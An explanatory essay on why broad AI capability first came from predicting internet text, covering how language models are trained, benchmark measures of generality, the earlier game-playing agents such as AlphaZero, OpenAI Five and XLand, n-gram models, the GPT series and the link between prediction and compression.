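# Why general AI ability came first from predicting internet text

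## What is the claim, and how does a model learn from text?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, trained further to make it useful. A neural network is a large web of simple calculations whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The biggest language models have trillions of weights. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models.

Before language models drew much notice, neural networks had beaten the best human players at Go and learned to recognise faces and transcribe speech, but each network did one job. Language models were the first AI systems with broad competence. In late 2026 they write software, answer questions on most academic subjects and sometimes translate at least as well as professionals, as Jurafsky and Martin report in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a widely used textbook. But when Hong (2026), in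 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Why did breadth arrive by way of text, and not through robots, games or film? A common explanation, in its strong form, is that human-written text was the only source of training data at once huge, nearly free, broad in subject and dense in reasoning, so that predicting it gave general capability first. That sentence makes three separate assertions:

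1. Text is special as content. People write down facts, arguments, plans and explanations, and a system that learns to predict such writing has to pick up some of what lies behind it.
2. Prediction is special as a method. It draws a great deal of learning from each page, with no teacher to grade the work.
3. The stock of text was special in size and price. Trillions of words already sat on the internet for other reasons.

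Any of these could be true without the others. The essayist Gwern recognised this in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an early and influential defence of training ever larger models. Gwern grants that a model that predicted text as well as a person does would have to understand it, but had long found the argument unconvincing because reaching that level might have taken more text than exists, even if the content was rich enough in principle.

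In *Language and Thought* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild defends a related but stronger claim, that only AI systems with extensive training in natural language reason well across many domains. He names results that would prove this wrong. One is a video system, trained without language, that continues film clips in ways that show a grasp of causes, number and people's goals. Another is a game-playing system that learns new games as fast as people do. Either result would refute Rothschild's claim but not the historical one, since text would still have come first. It would also weaken the first assertion by showing that training on other content can produce the same ability.

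### Learning from one sentence

Jurafsky and Martin use the words "So long and thanks for all" as their running example. Training on them takes four steps.

The first step is to cut the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and predicts. A token is a word or a piece of one, about 0.8 of an English word on average. The example has six tokens, one for each word. Words in other languages often split into more tokens. In the textbook, a German title of 12 words becomes 27 tokens. Every token comes from a fixed list, which had 50,257 entries for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

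Next, the model receives the opening tokens and computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook's model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

The third step compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The prediction loss, also known as cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token:

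loss = −log₂(probability of the true token)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gives the true token a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits, so the loss is large when the model gives the true token a very low probability. The table works through the whole example. The probability in its last row comes from the textbook, and the others are round figures to keep the arithmetic easy.

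| Tokens so far | True next token | Probability given to it | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | long | 1/8 | 3 |
| So long | and | 1/16 | 4 |
| So long and | thanks | 1/4 | 2 |
| So long and thanks | for | 1/2 | 1 |
| So long and thanks for | all | 0.44 | 1.18 |

The average is about 2.2 bits per token. The six words yield five exercises, each with its answer supplied. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) points out that one passage of text becomes many training examples, depending on where the model has to take over. Training always continues from the true text, so a wrong top prediction doesn't affect the next row.

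The last step is to adjust the weights. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss to calculate how a slight change in each weight would affect it. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Afterwards the model might give "all" a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.44, and the other candidates a little less, since the probabilities must add up to one. The model uses the same weights for every other sentence, so an adjustment tends to last only if it also helps, or at least does no harm, elsewhere. The process then repeats on more text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

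People can predict text too. Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted to measure how much information English carries, so he had volunteers guess a passage letter by letter and corrected their mistakes. In his example, which Jurafsky and Martin reprint, the volunteer guesses all of "THE" correctly but misses the first three letters of "ROOM" before getting the fourth. Most wrong guesses come at the beginnings of words, where many continuations are possible. Training a language model uses the same kind of corrections to adjust the model.

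A model that predicts the next token can also write. A program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The same loop can answer questions. If the text so far is "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" followed by a cue for an answer, "Charles" is a likely next token and "Darwin" is likely to follow it, because the web contains many questions followed by their answers.

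### From base model to assistant

This kind of training is called self-supervised learning. The right answers are already in the data, so nobody has to label it. A program that learns to recognise dogs from photographs normally needs a person to mark which photographs show dogs. With text, Jurafsky and Martin write, "the natural sequence of words is its own supervision".

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text in a very large dataset, such as billions of web pages, books and Wikipedia. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, since either can follow a question on a web page.

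Later stages turn the base model into a product. Developers train it on examples of instructions and good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people preferred one over the other. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its own attempts. The textbook's example is counting the slices in two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 each. The model writes out its working, a program checks whether the answer is 48, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. One complete attempt, ending in a score, is called an episode.

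The claim credits pretraining, so it matters how much these later stages contribute. They certainly change behaviour. UT Austin's lecture slides *How models are made* report that human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and had only pretraining. But the raters were judging helpfulness on one set of prompts, and a model can be more helpful without knowing more. For the finished systems, "next-token predictor" is at best a partial description. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the phrase confuses the task that shaped the network with what goes on inside it, which the task does not settle.

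A scaling law is a measured pattern in which loss falls predictably as model size, data or computation grows. In the formula that Gwern's essay applies to GPT-3, loss varies with computation raised to the power −0.048, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by about a tenth. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the best model size and the best amount of data each grow roughly with the square root of computation. A developer with a hundred times the computation should therefore want a model ten times larger and ten times as much text, so continued improvement depends on the supply of text.

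### What counts as general

General capability here means competence across many unrelated subjects and tasks, including ones nobody specifically trained the model to do. Rothschild also requires the system to combine different kinds of knowledge in a single inference. He tested GPT-4o by asking what happens to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. It replied that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off, an answer that requires some knowledge of tables, paper rolls and gravity.

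The usual way to measure general ability is to give a model many tests and see whether it does well on all of them. Epoch AI combines dozens of standard tests, called benchmarks, into one Capabilities Index, which it likens to an IQ score. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has since reached 166.

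A single number can capture most of the variation in models' benchmark scores, but not all of it. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took a leaderboard from July 2026 and examined the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve of the study's benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores. This is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything; release date alone explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Several factors also predicted withheld scores slightly better than one did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly reports that its one-number scale predicts scores well, but that models specialise. It cites an analysis with a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", that represents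 being strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives a less flattering picture by comparing AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. They did well in areas that depend on knowledge but had severe deficits in long-term memory. An index that ranks models against one another would not reveal a weakness they all share.

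Two cautions apply to every such figure. The first is that answers leak into training data. On SWE-bench, a test made of real software repairs, the best scores in the UT Austin slides rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 95.5% in June 2026, partly on different subsets of the problems, and some models could recite the official fix from the problem's identifier alone. The second, which bears directly on the claim, is that most of these tests use words. Zhu's main analysis leaves out the one candidate benchmark that mixed text with images, because requiring it would have cut the sample by about a third. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show impressively general ability, but these tests would not measure it. Part of the lead that text-trained systems hold on such indices therefore comes from how the tests measure ability. Rothschild proposes wordless tests, continuing a film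 clip or learning an unfamiliar game, which are fairer to the alternatives.

### The rival sources

Three other sources looked at least as promising. Simulated environments are games and other computed worlds in which a program can act and be scored. Video shows objects, people and events in motion. Robot data record machines doing physical tasks, often while a person steers them by remote control (teleoperation). According to the New Atlantis essay *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, most AI laboratories, including OpenAI, put most of their resources into games and robotics before language models became dominant, and language was a neglected area.

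Video is the strongest challenge to the assertion about content, because it seems to match text on the other two. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that both are abundant online and that both allow self-supervised prediction, with the next frame in place of the next token. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) describes an experiment that continued training a language model on video cut into visual tokens. After training to predict the next visual token, the model scored 52.6 on video tests and 53.8 on image tests. Training it to predict a written caption of the next frame did no better, at 52.5 and 53.5, and left it 1.5 points worse at language. Prediction therefore carries over to video without needing written labels. But the model had already learned from text, so the experiment does not show whether video alone would have produced general capability.

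A model can also learn by prediction from robot recordings. In the set-up Potter describes, the model receives camera images and the robot's current state, then predicts the next movement. Training adjusts its weights to bring that prediction closer to what the human operator did. The procedure is close to the one for continuing "So long and thanks for all", so the obvious things to compare are the number and cost of the recordings.

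A simulator can generate new game experience for as long as someone pays for the computer, so games don't lack training data. But a program that learns a game by reinforcement may finish a long episode with only a win or a loss to learn from, whereas pretraining provides a token's worth of information at every step, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* observes.

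## How did text prediction overtake learning in games and simulated worlds?

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a collection of games, websites and other programs for training agents. An agent is a program that chooses actions and sees the results. Agents in Universe looked at the screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse. Many researchers expected general AI to come from this sort of practice. Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Issue 19* of the newsletter *Import AI* that data had once been the crucial resource but that competition was now over "environments and computation, rather than static datasets". Clark saw the same idea behind new game platforms from Facebook, DeepMind and Microsoft. Less than four years later, the AI system with the broadest abilities was OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned from a static dataset of text.

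### Agents that learned by playing

The work that led to Universe began at DeepMind, where Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks on the screen images of old console games such as Pong and Breakout. For every action that the joystick allowed, the network estimated a value, Q, which stands for all the points that the player can expect from then on. The estimates have to satisfy a rule called the Bellman equation:

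Q(s, a) = the expected value of r + γ × (the highest Q available in s′)

Here s is the situation on the screen, a is the action, r is the points it earns immediately, and s′ is the situation that follows. γ is slightly below 1, so later points count for a little less. The equation says that an action is worth the points it earns now plus the slightly discounted worth of the best next action. Training adjusts the weights to bring the left side closer to the right.

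After 10 million frames of training, the method beat all earlier ones on six of seven games and a human expert on three. By 2020 a later system had succeeded at 57 Atari games, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning. But although DeepMind could reuse the training method from one game to the next, it trained a new network for each game, so nothing learned in one carried over to another.

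OpenAI wanted Universe to change that. In its announcement, *Universe* (2016), OpenAI complained that agents started every task from scratch and pressed buttons at random through tens of millions of trials. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten a world champion at Go, could not learn another board game by being told the rules. OpenAI aimed to build a single agent that would use its experience of some Universe tasks to master unfamiliar ones quickly. The early results were more modest. Agents learned Pong and several racing games, but they failed at some browser tasks until they had human demonstrations to imitate.

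DeepMind's AlphaZero had a better source of practice because it played against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and no advice on how to play. At each turn, its network gave a probability to every move and forecast the result. A search used those numbers to try out 800 continuations. Training pushed the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured, and its forecast towards the actual result. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) and 21 million of Go. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, and then played 100 games against it without a loss.

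Again, each game had its own network, and the design made this almost unavoidable. The chess network output a probability for each of 4,672 possible moves, and the Go network did so for 362, so nothing learned from chess could be used in Go.

Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, was a harder test. A match takes about 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions from the program, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. In 2019, OpenAI Five became the first AI system to beat the world champions at an esport. OpenAI (2019) estimated that it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself over ten months. When OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including games its opponents abandoned.

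OpenAI Five had still learned only part of one game. It could play 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes (characters), and hand-written rules decided which items to buy (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). OpenAI spent several weeks training it with up to 25 heroes. Its play with the added heroes reached roughly the 95th percentile of players, but was improving too slowly to be ready for the championship match.

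Some things did carry over. OpenAI Five had only played alongside copies of itself, yet it cooperated with human teammates without extra training, which surprised its developers. They also kept training the same network through more than twenty changes to its design and to the game. OpenAI used the same training software to teach a robotic hand to turn a block, but with a separate network that had learned nothing from Dota.

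AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, ranked above 99.8% of rated human players in 2019. It had a separate network for each of the game's three races. Although AlphaStar could practice without limit, DeepMind found it useful to have it imitate nearly a million recorded human games before it improved by playing other versions of itself.

### Why the skill stayed narrow

A simulator contains only what its authors put in. Dota's programmers wrote hundreds of thousands of lines of game logic, but none of it deals with cooking, contract law or why people apologise, so an agent wouldn't learn about these things even if it played for another 45,000 years.

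Learning from a game also requires a score that a program can read, whereas a text prediction can be scored by comparing it with the actual next word. Universe's first release had 1,000 Flash games, but only 100 came with a readable score, even though OpenAI had built a network to read points off the screen. In Dota, a win or loss alone was too little to learn from, so Berner and colleagues also rewarded things like collecting resources, and relied on team members' knowledge of the game to choose what to reward.

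Practice at one game also didn't help much with the next. DeepMind had hoped it would with Atari, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay recounts that training on one game usually got in the way of learning another. One likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which the weight changes for a new task overwrite those that an old task relied on. In 2016 DeepMind researchers published a partial remedy, which slows learning in the weights that matter most for old tasks. This helps a network keep its old skills but doesn't make them useful for new tasks.

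People use what they already know about the world when they play a new game. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple platform game to make its ladders, keys and enemies unrecognizable. The rules stayed the same, but players took more than twenty minutes to finish instead of about two. An agent that starts from random weights has no prior knowledge to use, so it faces a similar difficulty in every game.

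Researchers who took part in the games work have since blamed its failure to generalise on this missing background. The OpenAI researcher Shunyu Yao calls that background "priors" in the 2025 essay *The Second Half*, and argues that researchers worked on learning algorithms and environments but let almost every agent start from nothing. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on web-browsing agents for Universe, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that the field's turn to games had been "a misstep". Karpathy said "you have to get the language model first", because an agent that presses keys at random on a web page almost never earns a reward and so almost never learns.

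Both judgements were made in hindsight, and Yao's own early work complicates them. Around 2019 Yao built an agent for text adventure games on top of GPT-2. It needed millions of steps to improve at one game, and the improvement did not carry over to others. Yao now thinks that knowledge of language was not enough, at least at GPT-2's level, and that the agent also needed to be able to reason in words before it acted.

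### The best case for simulation

All of these agents practised on one game or a small fixed set, so perhaps they only lacked variety. Some evidence for this comes from experiments, cited in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, in which a program generated a game's levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

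DeepMind pursued the idea much further in XLand, a three-dimensional world that generates its own tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that builds a landscape out of tiles, scatters objects over it, and makes up a goal for each player by combining simple relations such as being near, on, seeing or holding something. In hide and seek, one player's goal is "see the opponent" and the other's is "do not let the opponent see me". A more complicated goal might be "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent who is not holding the yellow one". The simulator can check any such goal at every moment and gives the player a point for each moment it is met, so nobody has to design a score for each game.

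The system also kept generating new tasks based on the agent's current performance, which worked far better than drawing tasks at random. After 700,000 games, the agent could score on every test task that a person could solve. These included versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had never played. When it did not know how to reach a goal, it tried things until it recognised that it had succeeded. About half an hour of further training could greatly improve its performance on a new task, while an agent starting from scratch often failed completely.

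This is real transfer, and DeepMind got it without pretraining on text. In 2023 it followed with AdA, an agent that worked out unfamiliar tasks in a larger version of XLand about as quickly as people did. Rothschild said that one result that would refute his claim about language is a game-playing system that learns new games as fast as humans, and AdA comes close to that. Whether it qualifies depends on how new a game has to be. In the original XLand, every object is a cube, sphere, pyramid or slab, in black, purple or yellow, and the controls and physics never change. People can learn games that differ more than this, as when a draughts player takes up poker.

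Training agents in varied simulated worlds made their abilities general, but only across the situations that the designers had made possible. For an agent to learn tax law in a simulator, somebody would have to build tax law into it, probably using material from books. Video models can now generate worlds too, but the variety in those worlds comes from recordings.

DeepMind aimed more directly for breadth with another system, Gato. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single network on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. They converted words, images, button presses and arm movements into one long sequence of tokens, then used the same kind of network as a language model to predict the words and actions in it. Much of the data came from specialist agents that researchers first had to train on their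 own tasks.

Gato showed that one set of weights can hold hundreds of skills, but it is much less clear that the skills help one another. Two years later, *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), a paper on a similar agent, reported that the agent's developers knew of no work demonstrating such transfer across domains.

### Two trillion tokens in 2007

Text had reached an enormous scale before any of this began. In 2007 Brants and colleagues at Google built language models for machine translation from up to 2 trillion tokens, most of them from the web. These were n-gram models, which are essentially tables of how often each short run of words occurs. To judge how likely "all" is after "So long and thanks for", a five-word model looks only at the last four words and divides two counts:

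score = count("long and thanks for all") ÷ count("long and thanks for")

If the full run of words never occurs in the data, the program drops the first word, looks up "and thanks for all" instead, and multiplies the result by 0.4 as a penalty. The Google team called this method Stupid Backoff. Their largest model held about 300 billion word sequences, and the translations were still improving with each doubling of the data.

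In their 2009 article *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, three other Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made the general claim that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They had good evidence for this in translation and speech recognition.

Google's 2007 model could not hold a conversation or summarise an article, yet OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only about 300 billion tokens, roughly a seventh of what Google had used. GPT-2's dataset was 40 gigabytes, or something like 10 billion tokens, which is about half of one per cent of Google's total. Google had more than enough text for general capability thirteen years before GPT-3, so abundant text cannot be the whole explanation.

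Counting word sequences hardly generalises. Even if "the cat chased the mouse" appears a thousand times in an n-gram model's training text, those counts don't help it predict "the kitten chased the mouse", which is a different row in the table. More data helps slowly because there are so many possible rows. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000⁵ five-word sequences, or about 3 × 10²³, and nearly all of them will never appear in any collection of text. A five-word model also ignores everything more than four words back, so it cannot follow an argument or keep track of who is speaking.

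Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with 5 trillion tokens and no limit on sequence length. Their model, Infini-gram, predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time. That is impressive for a method that only looks things up, but it could not work out an answer that nobody had written down.

### From one neuron to GPT-3

A small result in 2017 suggested that neural networks could learn things from text that they weren't explicitly taught. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, even though the network was given no sentiment labels. It presumably learned the distinction because happy and angry customers go on to write different things. A simple classifier that used the network's internal values set a record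 on a standard test of sentiment in film reviews. The network's knowledge was still narrow, since it was trained only on product reviews.

GPT-1 followed in June 2018. OpenAI trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further on each of 12 language tasks, including answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It beat the best existing systems on nine of them. The same pretrained network was the starting point for all 12 tasks, whereas AlphaZero had to start from scratch for each game.

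GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. This time OpenAI tested the model without training it on the tasks. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article, since people on the internet often write that before a short version. To test reading comprehension, they gave the model a passage and a conversation about it, and it matched or beat three of four earlier systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. However, its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it answered only about 4% of a set of factual questions correctly.

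GPT-3, released in May 2020, was 117 times as large as GPT-2. It could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. For instance, if the input is three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is the French translation of the fourth. Given examples in this way, GPT-3 correctly answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test and 65% of a set of SAT analogies, compared with an average of 57% for college applicants. It added two-digit numbers correctly every time, three-digit numbers about 80% of the time, and four-digit numbers only about a quarter of the time. *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that people also found it could write working JavaScript tutorials, which none of the standard test scores would have led anyone to expect.

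These results are weak by the standards of 2026. But unlike the game agents, GPT-3 had some ability in analogies, arithmetic and JavaScript, though nobody had trained it for any of them.

### Was it the data, the network or the computing power?

Neural networks removed the first weakness of the n-gram models. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, which it adjusts during training, and tokens used in similar ways end up with similar lists. What the network learns about "cat" therefore applies, to some extent, to "kitten".

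The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017, dealt with the second weakness. Earlier language networks mostly read one word after another and had to store everything they had read in a memory of fixed size. A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available. Before each prediction, it calculates how relevant each of them is and weights them accordingly, a process called attention. GPT-3 could look back over 2,048 tokens, compared with four words for Google's 2007 model. When Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two kinds of network in 2020, the older kind matched the transformer over the first few dozen tokens of a passage but stopped improving before the hundredth, while the transformer continued to benefit from the extra context. The transformer also processes all the positions in a training passage at once, which suits modern chips and made very large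 models affordable to train.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* uses addition to illustrate another reason that size matters. A network can lower its loss at first by memorising particular sums, and for a small dataset that is the easiest solution. But the internet contains too many sums to memorise, so with enough data and training, the most compact way to predict them is to learn how to add. On this account, a small or briefly trained network never gets past the shortcuts. This is plausible, though GPT-3's trouble with adding four-digit numbers suggests that it had not fully learned a general method.

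The computing power this takes can be compared with the amount used for games. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion calculations a second for a whole day.

| System | Year | Petaflop/s-days | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | about 1,860 | Play Go |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | about 1 | Twelve language tasks, after some training on each |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | about 770 | Play Dota 2 with 17 heroes |
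| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3,640 | A wide range of language tasks, from a few examples |

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which DeepMind developed AlphaZero, was trained with half as much computation as GPT-3 and learned one board game. OpenAI Five used hundreds of times as much as GPT-1. Text prediction needed a great deal of computation to reach GPT-3's level, but the same laboratories used comparable amounts on games, and only text prediction produced broad ability.

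Some researchers go further and argue that the data also matter more than the network. James Betker, an OpenAI engineer, argued this in a 2023 blog post, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*. He had trained many models and found that different designs, trained on the same data for long enough, end up behaving in much the same way. A 2024 experiment by Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia mostly supports this. They trained models with 8 billion weights on the same text, some of them transformers and others using Mamba, a newer design without attention. The Mamba models matched or beat the transformers on many tests, but they were worse at copying from their input and at learning from examples in it, the ability that made GPT-3 striking. A hybrid of the two designs did best.

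So the transformer is probably replaceable, and among good modern networks the data explain most of what a model knows. But Betker's view does not apply to 2007, when Google had the data and used a method that could learn little from them. Gato had a transformer, but its data came largely from games and robots. It learned its 604 tasks and showed no sign of GPT-3's versatility. The comparison is rough, because Gato had less than 1% as many weights as GPT-3, though it fits the rest of the evidence. General capability needed both broad data and a network that could generalise from them, and until 2020 only text prediction had combined the two at scale.

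### Game agents now start from language models

Developers still pursue the aims of Universe, but with different methods. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, uses a web browser much as Universe agents were supposed to. The Decoder reports that one of its developers traced it back to about 2017 and said its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2", after the web-browsing project developed alongside Universe. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, as Karpathy told Patel, so the agents start with some knowledge of things like flight bookings before they click on anything.

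DeepMind has also moved to building its game-playing agents around a language model. Its first SIMA agent, from 2024, learned from recordings of people playing a range of commercial video games, and could follow instructions in everyday language, such as "climb the ladder". This time, practice in several games did help with others. An agent trained on all but one of the games did nearly as well on the missing one, on average, as an agent trained only on that game. For SIMA 2, in November 2025, DeepMind put its Gemini language model at the centre of the agent. This roughly doubled the success rate, and the agent could now explain what it planned to do and attempt tasks in games that were new to it.

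Agents meant to work in both games and other settings are usually adapted from models that had already learned from text and images. *OmniActor* (2025) describes three recent examples, Magma, GEA and NaviMaster, which together cover screens, games, navigation and robot control.

Some strong game agents still contain no language model. DeepMind's DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, learned from scratch to find diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes many steps with very little reward along the way. It used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, but like the Atari system of 2013, it started afresh on each one. Nvidia's NitroGen is a more serious exception because it transfers between games. It learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games, and on unfamiliar games it succeeded up to 52% more often than a model trained from scratch. Human players had put the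 videos online, with their button presses visible on the screen.

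## What does text contain that makes predicting it so instructive?

A language model lowers its loss by learning whatever makes the next token easier to guess. In English that includes spelling and grammar, but also facts about the world and people's reasons for saying things. Claude Shannon's guessing game was an early attempt to measure how much all of this helps with prediction.

### How predictable is English?

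Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) treats text as a sequence drawn from 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If every symbol were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27, or 4.76 bits. Knowing how common each letter is lowers this to 4.03 bits, and also knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.32. People predict far better than these letter statistics allow. After seeing 100 letters of a passage, Shannon's volunteer guessed the next letter correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100. From the numbers of guesses, Shannon calculated that the entropy of English, the best possible predictor's average loss per letter, is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. A 1978 experiment in which people bet on the next letter put the upper limit at 1.25 bits, according to Teahan and Cleary's *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (1996).

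Shannon also explained why a good predictor can shorten a message. In one passage of 129 letters, the volunteer guessed 89 correctly. Suppose someone replaces those 89 with dashes and sends the result to the volunteer's identical twin, who always makes the same guesses. The twin's guess is right wherever there is a dash, so the twin can restore the whole passage from the 40 remaining letters.

A language model can play the part of the twin, using a method called arithmetic coding. Take "So long and thanks for all" again, and suppose that the sender and receiver have the same model and both already have the word "So". The sender takes the line from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next token a stretch as long as its probability, so "long", at 1/8, gets an eighth of the line. The sender then divides that eighth among the tokens that might follow "So long", and "and" gets a sixteenth of it. After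 five tokens, the remaining stretch has a length of

1/8 × 1/16 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 0.44 ≈ 0.00043

Any number inside that stretch identifies the sentence, and 13 binary digits (bits) are enough to write one. The same five words take up 192 bits as ordinary computer text.

The five losses add up to 11.18 bits, and arithmetic coding needs at most two bits more than the total loss, so lowering the loss amounts to shortening the code. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, conclude that the usual way of training language models already trains them for maximum compression.

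They tested this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Surprisingly, although Chinchilla had learned from text, it also compressed small greyscale images to 48.0%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images, and recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for sound. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. A network with only 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia alone, more than doubled the size of the images.

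These figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, so if they had to be sent along with one gigabyte of data, gzip would give a much smaller total. The result for sound came from low-quality audio and may not hold for better recordings. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) compared FLAC with Llama 2, a text-trained model with 7 billion weights, and FLAC won 11 of 12 comparisons. Text seems to teach a model to spot and continue many kinds of patterns, but not much about how sound is structured.

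### What the last bits require

The number of bits a model saves doesn't show what it had to learn to save them. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that a model makes the easy savings first, and that the small ones at the end require something like thought. Gwern's rough stages are as follows.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; every possible byte is equally likely |
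| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Word order; some sentences make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genre; a few sentences at a time sound human |
| About 0.7 | As much as a human reader, on Gwern's estimate |

One of Gwern's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't tell whether Janelle is a "he" or a "she" loses one bit on the pronoun. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, which barely changes the average loss, even though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Errors such as a dead character speaking ten sentences later, or ice cream melting in a freezer, add even less to the average loss because they are rarer.

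Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has popularised a more demanding example. At the end of a detective novel, the inspector gathers everyone in the library and says, "The murderer is..." A model that has learned only grammar can predict that a name comes next. A model that has also kept track of the characters can narrow the options to six suspects and give each a probability of 1/6, for a loss of 2.58 bits. A model that has worked out who the murderer is might give the right name a probability of 0.9, for a loss of only 0.15 bits.

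Training also rewards a model that follows some of the clues but can't yet solve the case, provided that it can take in enough of the book at once. Noticing that the butler was in Paris leaves five suspects and saves about a quarter of a bit. Realising that the killer must have been left-handed saves a whole bit if that rules out half the suspects.

The full saving of 2.4 bits is only about five millionths of a bit per character when averaged over a novel of some 450,000 characters. But training corrects the weights for a bad guess at the murderer's name right away, not only after averaging over the whole book, and the correction can last if the same ability helps predict other texts. Alibis, motives and elimination also matter in court reports, medical case histories and arguments about who is to blame.

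A theory that Michaud and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2023 shows how this could produce the smooth scaling laws that developers observe. Suppose that a model learns separate skills, starting with the ones that text calls for most often, and that the need for the *k*th skill falls off in proportion to 1/*k*^(1+α), where α is a positive number. After the model has learned *n* skills, the loss that better skills could still remove is the sum over all the rest:

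remaining loss ∝ 1/(*n*+1)^(1+α) + 1/(*n*+2)^(1+α) + ... ≈ 1/(α*n*^α)

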